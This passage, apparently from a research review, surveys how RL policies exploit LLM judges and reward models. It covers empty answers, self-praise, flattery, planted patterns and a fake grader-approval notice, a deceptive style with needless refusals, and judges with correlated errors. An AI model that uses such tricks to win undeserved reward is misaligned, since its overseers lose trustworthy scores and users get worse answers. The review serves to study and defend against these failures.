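| | 0.5B policy, LLM judge | 1.5B policy, LLM judge | 0.5B policy, rule-based check |
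|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best in all three columns. The KL penalty prevented the 1.5B policy from collapsing, but lowered the 0.5B policy's score by 8 points when the reward came from a rule-based check. Even with gradient regularisation, the 0.5B policy solved fewer problems with the judge (41 percent) than with the rule (56 percent).

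The method also did best on open-ended instructions, where a 3B policy's answers beat the reference answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the KL penalty and 44 percent with no penalty. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and chose the winners, so a policy that had learned GPT-4.1 nano's quirks would have scored well.

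Ackermann and colleagues' theory covers only errors that form sharp peaks. They acknowledge that a judge might also be consistently wrong across broad regions, and that their method could then lead a policy into one, although they did not see this happen. Such regions may be common. A judge that accepts 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 in a tidy solution would probably accept it in many other tidy solutions too. Changing a few words would then barely affect the reward, so a penalty on steepness would not push the policy out of the region.

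## Which of a judge's flaws a model finds

A judge can have many flaws, but a policy often exploits only one or two of them in a training run. If developers could predict which ones, they would know what to fix first.

A flaw matters for reward hacking when it creates a loophole, meaning a feature of an output that raises the judge's score without raising true quality. Whether a feature is a loophole depends on the task. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so a judge is right to prefer them there. If the judge also preferred them in a letter of condolence, they would be a loophole.

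### Length, formatting and flattery

Bigger differences between two answers tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a judge is responding to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Because the model had rewritten both versions, they differed mainly in the feature. For each feature, the researchers collected 100 such pairs and asked three people which answer in each pair was better. They then gave the pairs to four reward models and three LLM judges.

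The judges disagreed with the majority of people on 39 percent of the pairs. The reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked the lists too, so the two disagreed on only about 15 percent of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. A vague answer might be that exercise supports health and well-being, while a specific one would be that exercise reduces the fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The LLM judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people.

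Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the comparisons used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry formula would turn these percentages into leads in reward score of 0.64 and 0.18 points. Jargon may have got its small lead because people who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary, and a reward model can't easily separate vocabulary from knowledge.

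Retraining the reward models on extra pairs, in which the exaggerated answer always lost, reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The gain is modest given that the researchers knew exactly which features to correct.

Training shows how a policy responds to the preferences these tests reveal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined policies trained against rubrics. In one case, summarised in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should mention. The trained policy's answers became more complete, but also much less concise and less accurate. The judge with the rubric preferred them to the original model's answers on 86 percent of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers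 on 78 percent. Some criteria rewarded advice to see a doctor, which a policy can give by adding the same sentence to every reply.

### Self-praise

A policy can also praise its own answer. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with an LLM judge that applied a rubric. One question asked for a derivation from statistical physics. The policy described the derivation without giving it, and added that the answer was factual, clearly labelled, at least 7,000 words long and in line with the rubric. The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's answer that contained formulas.

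After 600 training steps, about three quarters of the first policy's answers contained phrases of this kind. The researchers had the same judge regrade those answers without giving credit for claims of correctness or compliance. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its apparent success in training had come from the claims.

### Answers with no content

In the most extreme loophole, the judge accepts an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these answers correct even though it had been given the right answer.

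Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows how often each judge accepted the empty answers, alongside its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers.

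| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one phrase and collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
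| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

When judging answers to the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Qwen2.5 72B accepted a single colon as correct 91 percent of the time, GPT-4o did so 24 percent of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet 15 percent. GPT-4o accepted an answer that only promised to solve the problem step by step on 54 percent of these problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 58 percent of a set of high-school mathematics problems, but almost never on the general questions.

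A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did little to predict how often it accepted empty ones. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o differed in accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on VerifyBench, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty answers. Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting them either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and accepted fairly few empty answers, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more.

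Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot in mathematics. Qwen2.5 72B then accepted none of the empty answers on GSM8K, down from an average of 88 percent. This may be because a capable judge that sees the question starts solving it, reaches the reference answer and credits the policy with the result. That would also fit the weakness of the larger models, but the experiment doesn't establish it. On one collection of general questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer, removing it only lowered the acceptance rate from 62 to 50 percent.

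Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 67 to 51 percent for Qwen2.5 72B but raised it from 13 to 40 percent for the 7B model.

Zhao and colleagues proposed fixing this by training a judge on examples of the failure. They had GPT-4o mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the whole set. The smaller judge, Master-RM 7B, rejected almost all of the ten phrases, including the punctuation marks, which were quite unlike the sentences it had trained on. It also agreed with people on ordinary answers about as well as before.

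However, much of that improvement came from training on the 160,000 ordinary answers. Multi-sub RM, the same 7B model trained without the new examples, already accepted just 1.1 percent of the empty answers. The new examples mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as an 11 percent acceptance rate for "Thought process:" on general questions. The test used ten fixed phrases, so it doesn't show what a policy trained against the repaired judge would find.

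### Why a known flaw may go unused

Training only reinforces what the policy has already written. If a judge accepts a phrase that the policy never produces, the policy cannot learn that the phrase increases its reward.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a judge's weaknesses alone can be a misleading guide to whether a policy will hack it. They trained a 7B policy on mathematics problems, using a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to judge answers that a rule-based check had rejected. The policy averaged 57.3 percent on six benchmarks, 2.3 points better than with the rules alone, and showed no sign of hacking the judge. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to grade more accurately. The new judge recognised more right answers, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong, but a policy trained against it learned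 to hack it and peaked at 55.6 percent.

The original judge also accepted many nonsense answers when the researchers tested it on them directly. A developer who had run the same test might have discarded a judge that worked well in practice.

The self-praise experiment made the opposite comparison, with one judge and two policies. The policy that praised itself had first learned to imitate answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that some of those answers claimed compliance anyway. The other policy wrote its own answers during this preparatory stage and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps against the same judge, only 1.7 percent of its answers contained suspicious phrases, and regrading barely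 changed its score. The judge had the same flaw in both runs, but the first policy had probably picked up the habit that exploited it before reinforcement learning began.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, turned this idea into a prediction that they could test. They collected 14 kinds of worthless answer from the work of Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. These included a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", a fake system notice ordering the grader to approve, and a claim that the answer is correct by some unnamed theorem. For each pattern, they defined exposure as the number of rewarded examples that training could expect in its first step:

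$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here p is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the pattern, FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it, and 256 is the number of answers per training step. If 4 percent of the policy's answers are "{" and the judge accepts 60 percent of them, the exposure is about 6. If another pattern makes up only 0.3 percent of the answers and the judge accepts 90 percent of them, its exposure is about 0.7. The researchers predicted that the policy would exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

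The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the amounts, so that each pattern made up 0.3 percent of the examples for one policy, 1.2 percent for another and 4.0 percent for the third. This separated how common a pattern was from how highly the judge scored it.

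They ran group-relative training for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of them were controls without planted patterns. They counted a run as exploited when the share of test answers that were worthless and wrong but accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row.

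This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, and was the pattern the policy had written most often in only 2. In 5 runs, neither was true.

The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. To check the result, Lyu and colleagues prepared six more policies with just two planted patterns each, making up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of these policies for each of two judges.

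| Judge | Pattern | Share of policy's answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of an unnamed theorem | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs, and the researchers had recorded each prediction before training. It also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. By the formula they fitted to the main runs, a pattern with an exposure of 2 takes over after about 140 steps, and one with an exposure of 4 after about 70. This makes sense if a pattern needs a few hundred rewards to take over, because doubling the rate of reward halves the number of steps needed.

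The judge's false-positive rates alone predict which patterns a policy will exploit almost as well as exposure does. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94 percent of the time. Exposure mainly adds information about the order in which a policy will find the judge's loopholes.

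### Hard problems and accurate judges

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. In seven of the twelve pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with an exposure above 9 did not lead to exploitation.

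The cause is probably that group-relative training strongly reinforces rare successes. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the policy's early answers to hard problems, but nearly two thirds of its answers to easy ones. A trick that works 60 percent of the time gains nothing on the easy problems, because honest attempts succeed at least as often. The two sets also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. If it does, developers face an awkward choice, because a policy also has the most to learn from hard problems.

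Lyu and colleagues also repeated the comparison between Huang and colleagues' two judges. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9 percent accurate and the original model was 93.3 percent accurate. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Both judges faced the same three starting policies, so their different false-positive rates must explain why the fine-tuned judge was exploited more often.

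Blocking a single pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. In two runs, the researchers repeated training with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one instead. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of these runs but not in the other.

Exposure also does not predict which loophole a policy will end up using. In the Qwen2.5-7B run shown above, the policy began exploiting "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by the end "Thought process:" had replaced "{". Once nearly every answer in a group uses a trick, the policy can improve its reward only by switching to one that the judge accepts more often.

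These results come from a small policy working on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and planting the patterns makes them somewhat artificial. Without planting, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns could not have reached 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything, and the policies in the three control runs exploited nothing. Hacking does not require planted patterns, since Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into "Thought process:" without them. Opening phrases are a natural starting point because a policy that already writes them before real solutions only has to stop early. Larger policies may also find tricks that nobody has listed.

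Newer judges still have such flaws, though not always the same ones. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85 percent of problems but almost never accepted the other patterns. Qwen3.8-27B, another recent model, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of problems and almost nothing else.

### Planting the flaw in the judge

Another experiment planted flaws in the judge and left the policy's habits alone. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added half a point to an LLM judge's score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The feature was a set of particular words, a phrase of blessing, explicit self-praise or a special format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions.

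The policy exploited the planted flaw in six of the eight combinations. It never found the bonus for blessings when following instructions, or the bonus for the format when answering health questions. The researchers suspect that exposure was low, meaning that the policy hardly ever produced these features in those settings.

In the other six cases, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, although the bonus was the same size. It began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction task, the particular words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was much more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy did not begin exploiting it until step 478. Training on good answers apparently makes the features that accompany them more common, and this can happen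 before the policy begins to exploit those features. Six cases are too few to be sure of this pattern.

On a health benchmark, the score of the policy that learned self-praise dropped from 42.8 to 36.1, while that of a policy trained with a judge that had no planted flaw rose to 47.4.

### Testing judges with altered answers

Developers can look for loopholes in a judge before training by editing an answer and checking how its score changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes a software library that automates this. Some edits preserve the answer's meaning and should leave the score unchanged, while others alter the meaning and should change the score. A judge fails if turning a paragraph into bullet points raises the score, or if reversing the conclusion has no effect on it.

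Developers can also detect gaming after training by applying the same method to the trained policy's outputs. Wang, Shi and colleagues did something similar when they withdrew credit for self-praise, and the score fell by half. For their final comparisons, they also required a separate judge, GPT-4o mini, to quote the text that satisfied each criterion, then checked that the quotation was in the answer.

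Lyu and colleagues' results suggest testing the policy as well as the judge. They used 4,000 sampled answers, about 5 percent of the number in one training run, to estimate how often each policy wrote each pattern. Such a test is small enough to run routinely, but it requires a list of suspicious features. OpenAI has described two problems in its own products that testers would have had to anticipate and put on such a list.

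### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

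OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores answers in training with several weighted reward signals. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users don't rate the answers a model writes during training, so a learned judge presumably predicted their ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

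An invented example shows how this can happen without a fault in the primary signal. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.1 points lower on the primary signal and 0.3 points higher on the signal from users. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.02 points. With weights of 70 and 30 percent, it raises the total by 0.02, so training now encourages flattery even though the primary signal penalizes it as much as before.

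Users' ratings contain useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user who enjoys hearing that a bad plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up well before finding out how the plan goes.

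The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage figures, so it shared much of the bias of the reward that had caused the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements are good.

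Exposure would have been high on both counts here. Agreeable replies are common in a chatbot's ordinary output, and users reward them often.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The second case did much less harm but is better documented. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked it to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the release and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

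The creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the "Nerdy" option produced 2.5 percent of all replies but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The company then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended this, but the personality's instructions called for playful language, and a creature metaphor is an easy way to sound playful, so the reward could have favoured goblins while still doing much of what its designers wanted.

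OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the creature words also spread to answers without them. During training, the words became more common by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of answer. The model-written answers also went into the examples OpenAI used for later fine-tuning. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

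OpenAI's tests missed the habit of mentioning goblins because no benchmark score fell and no training measurement jumped. One "little goblin" in an answer may seem charming, and the problem is visible only across many answers. A test that altered surface features would have caught it easily, but only if someone had thought to include mentions of goblins among the features to alter.

The reused answers made a feature more common in GPT-5.5's outputs before reinforcement learning began, which left any judge that still rewarded the feature more open to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues did roughly the same to their policies on purpose. Few examples may be needed. In an experiment they cite, hacking behaviour returned during reinforcement learning after making up only about 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples.

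Fixing the judge was therefore only part of the solution. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to keep goblins out of the model's responses.

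## Wrong answers that convince, and judges that share the same errors

Goblins, self-praise and lone colons all look different from a good answer, so a developer who has noticed them can filter them out. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes another trick of this kind. Qwen3-4B, a small model, trained on HotpotQA questions with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5 to about 95 percent. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold type. A simple text search was enough to expose the trick. Only 6.7 percent of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer, which is about 6 percent of all its answers and much the same as before the jump.

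A wrong answer that looks right is harder to stop than a trick that a filter can block. Blocking a trick stops that trick, though the policy may respond by finding another, as Lyu and colleagues saw. In the experiment on school mathematics, a judge gave 0.82 to a solution whose only fault was one wrong sum. A style filter would not remove this solution, because the correct version looks the same apart from one digit, so the judge has to find the error.

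### Plausibility and correctness

A judge without a reference answer can solve the problem itself and compare, or it can go by appearances: whether the method suits the question, whether each line seems to follow, and whether the final number is a sensible size. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that LLM judges mostly go by appearances, even on problems they could solve. Scoring plausibility instead of correctness works well enough on ordinary outputs, where plausible answers are more often right, but training can break this correlation by making wrong answers more plausible.

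The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects, the judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$\text{gap} = (1 - a)\,\rho^+ - a\,\rho^-$$

The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. A policy that is right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points of undeserved approval, while one that is right 20 percent of the time can gain up to 80. Convincing wrong answers can therefore raise approval most for policies working at the limit of their ability.

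### The hidden-anchor study

In July 2026, Zhou measured this gap on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them itself, without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to make the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, and repeated the cycle. On 1,319 test questions, he compared the model's final answers with the correct numbers. He called this comparison a hidden anchor because neither the judge nor the training used it.

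The share of answers the judge marked correct rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 0.20. The final gap of 0.735 was close to the formula's ceiling of 0.79.

In another version, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct number and changed nothing else. Accuracy then rose by 3 points and the gap hardly moved, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were cleanly laid out and shorter on average than before, so the policy hadn't simply learned to pad or decorate them.

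The accuracy of 0.20 was artificial because Zhou had switched off the model's reasoning and allowed only a final answer with a brief explanation, to imitate a policy facing problems at the limit of its ability. With reasoning switched on, the same model started at 84 percent on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The gap was small because the policy made few mistakes, though the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers.

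The result also depended on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose well ahead of accuracy in three of the five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Judges that took no part in training

A model that grades itself might learn only its own quirks, and a different judge would then notice the errors. Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to four other judges, two of them from other companies. The table also includes an ensemble of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three models did.

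| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Right answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 93% |
| Strict ensemble of three | 44% → 55% | 64% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B had influenced the training. These figures come from one run. The ensemble's final rate averaged 65 percent over three runs, so 55 percent is the mildest result.

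The ensemble was hardly better than Llama, its strictest member. Llama alone accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers and 65 percent of the right ones, and adding the other two judges changed each figure by only a point or two. If the three judges had erred independently, all three would still have accepted about 47 percent of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). So most of the ensemble's failure came from each judge's high error rate, and only a little from the judges' extra tendency to accept the same wrong answers. But the high error rates were partly a shared weakness, since training against one judge had raised all three.

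### Answering before judging

On a smaller test, telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain reduced the share of wrong answers accepted after training only from 89 to 72 percent. Zhou then required the same judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, with the policy's solution still in view, and the share fell to 1.2 percent.

Zhou explains this as anchoring, in which seeing the answer biases the judge's own working towards it. A judge that works independently and accepts only an exact match can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was 7 percent here. When the judge was told to recompute the answer, its false-positive rate was ten times that, so it cannot have been working independently.

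In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and training used the resulting verdicts as the reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so this reward prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

In effect, the method has the judge write an answer key. It needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly. In a test on programming problems, an 8B judge's gap after choosing the best of 16 programs fell from 0.38 to 0.23, while a 1.7B judge's rose slightly because most of its own solutions were wrong. Some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning, since in the Gemma runs the judge that solved the problems first could write 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256. Zhou leaves essays and other open-ended work to future research.

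### When the strong judge accepts the deception too

On open-ended tasks, researchers often use a stronger model to check a weaker judge. Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those verdicts, trained policies against the smaller judges, and then used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

Training against judges that gave a score without reasoning failed in the familiar way, with most policies eventually getting the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty or giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent it either.

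With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. A researcher who looked only at the two sets of scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. All of them used a deceptive style the policy had learned, which combined needless refusals, invented justifications and praise for its own reply. In one case, the policy declined to write an essay on the habits a person should change to become successful. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's grading instructions several times to target this style, but the model still failed to detect it.

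The style also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark, the deceptive policy won about 90 percent of the comparisons in creative writing, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used deception to score 86 percent on those too. The developers of Rufus-Air had used the same benchmark as a separate check on their training. A high score from a second judge is weaker evidence than it seems, though these results don't suggest that Rufus-Air cheated.

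The small judges had first been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and this stage mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained a 4B judge without it, and on ordinary answers that judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well, scoring 85.1 out of 100 compared with 85.9 with the stage included. But the policies trained against it got high scores only from that judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. The researchers conclude that a good reasoning judge needs access to the stronger model's reasoning. Imitation may also have passed on that model's blind spots, so that answers that wrongly got high scores from the small judge got them from the large one too.

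In Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation, the hacking was visible because the stronger model's score fell. Here there was no such fall, because three judges approved the same bad answers. Their agreement could not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

### Correlated errors

Judges have correlated errors when they are wrong about the same items more often than their individual error rates would predict. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer for each pair.

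A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\phi}$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. More judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/φ, about 2.6.

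When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because two models from one company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

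Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and nine judges who disagree with a narrow majority of people may be right. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed labels, they provided 2.0. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the sentence pairs would have provided between 4 and 6, so people share errors too, though less.

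### When ensembles help

An ensemble of judges usually takes the average score, the majority verdict or the lowest score. The lowest score is the safest choice if the judges overrate different things. Suppose three judges each accept 20 percent of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, only 0.8 percent of wrong answers pass, but if their errors are identical, 20 percent still do.

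Reward models can also share errors. Two models fitted to different samples of comparisons may disagree about a strange output that neither has seen, and taking the lower score then removes the reward for it. But if people in both samples preferred lists, both models will overrate lists, and combining them won't correct this. Zhou cites earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

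Ensembles are most useful on ordinary outputs. Zhou had three judges assess wrong programs from a policy that had not trained against any of the judges. The best judge accepted 26 percent of these programs, and the strict ensemble accepted 16 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent, the ensemble would have accepted about 7 percent, so it achieved roughly half of the possible improvement.

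An ensemble also helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. In Kohli's main test, a majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, while the individual judges averaged 67.5 percent. The best judge scored 71.8 percent, and on three other tests the best judge beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a developer needs a set of correct answers to find out which judge is best. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely improved on a simple majority.

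Training against an ensemble removes much of this protection. When Zhou used the strict verdict of Qwen, Llama and Gemma as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not in the ensemble, rose from 56 to 85 percent, while true accuracy did not change. The policy could not earn the reward by exploiting one judge's quirk, so training favoured errors that convince judges in general.

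Zhou proves a related result about ensembles of judges. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is the ensemble, under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept never makes acceptance less likely. The theorem assumes that the judges' errors have only plausibility in common. It doesn't cover ensembles with a judge that ignores plausibility, such as one that works out its own answer first.

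### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements for confusing such choices with bias.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from differences in answer quality. They had 20 models answer 100 requests and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the answers out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with other models' answers that had scored within a quarter of a point of them. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted the rate at which the model chose a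 given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

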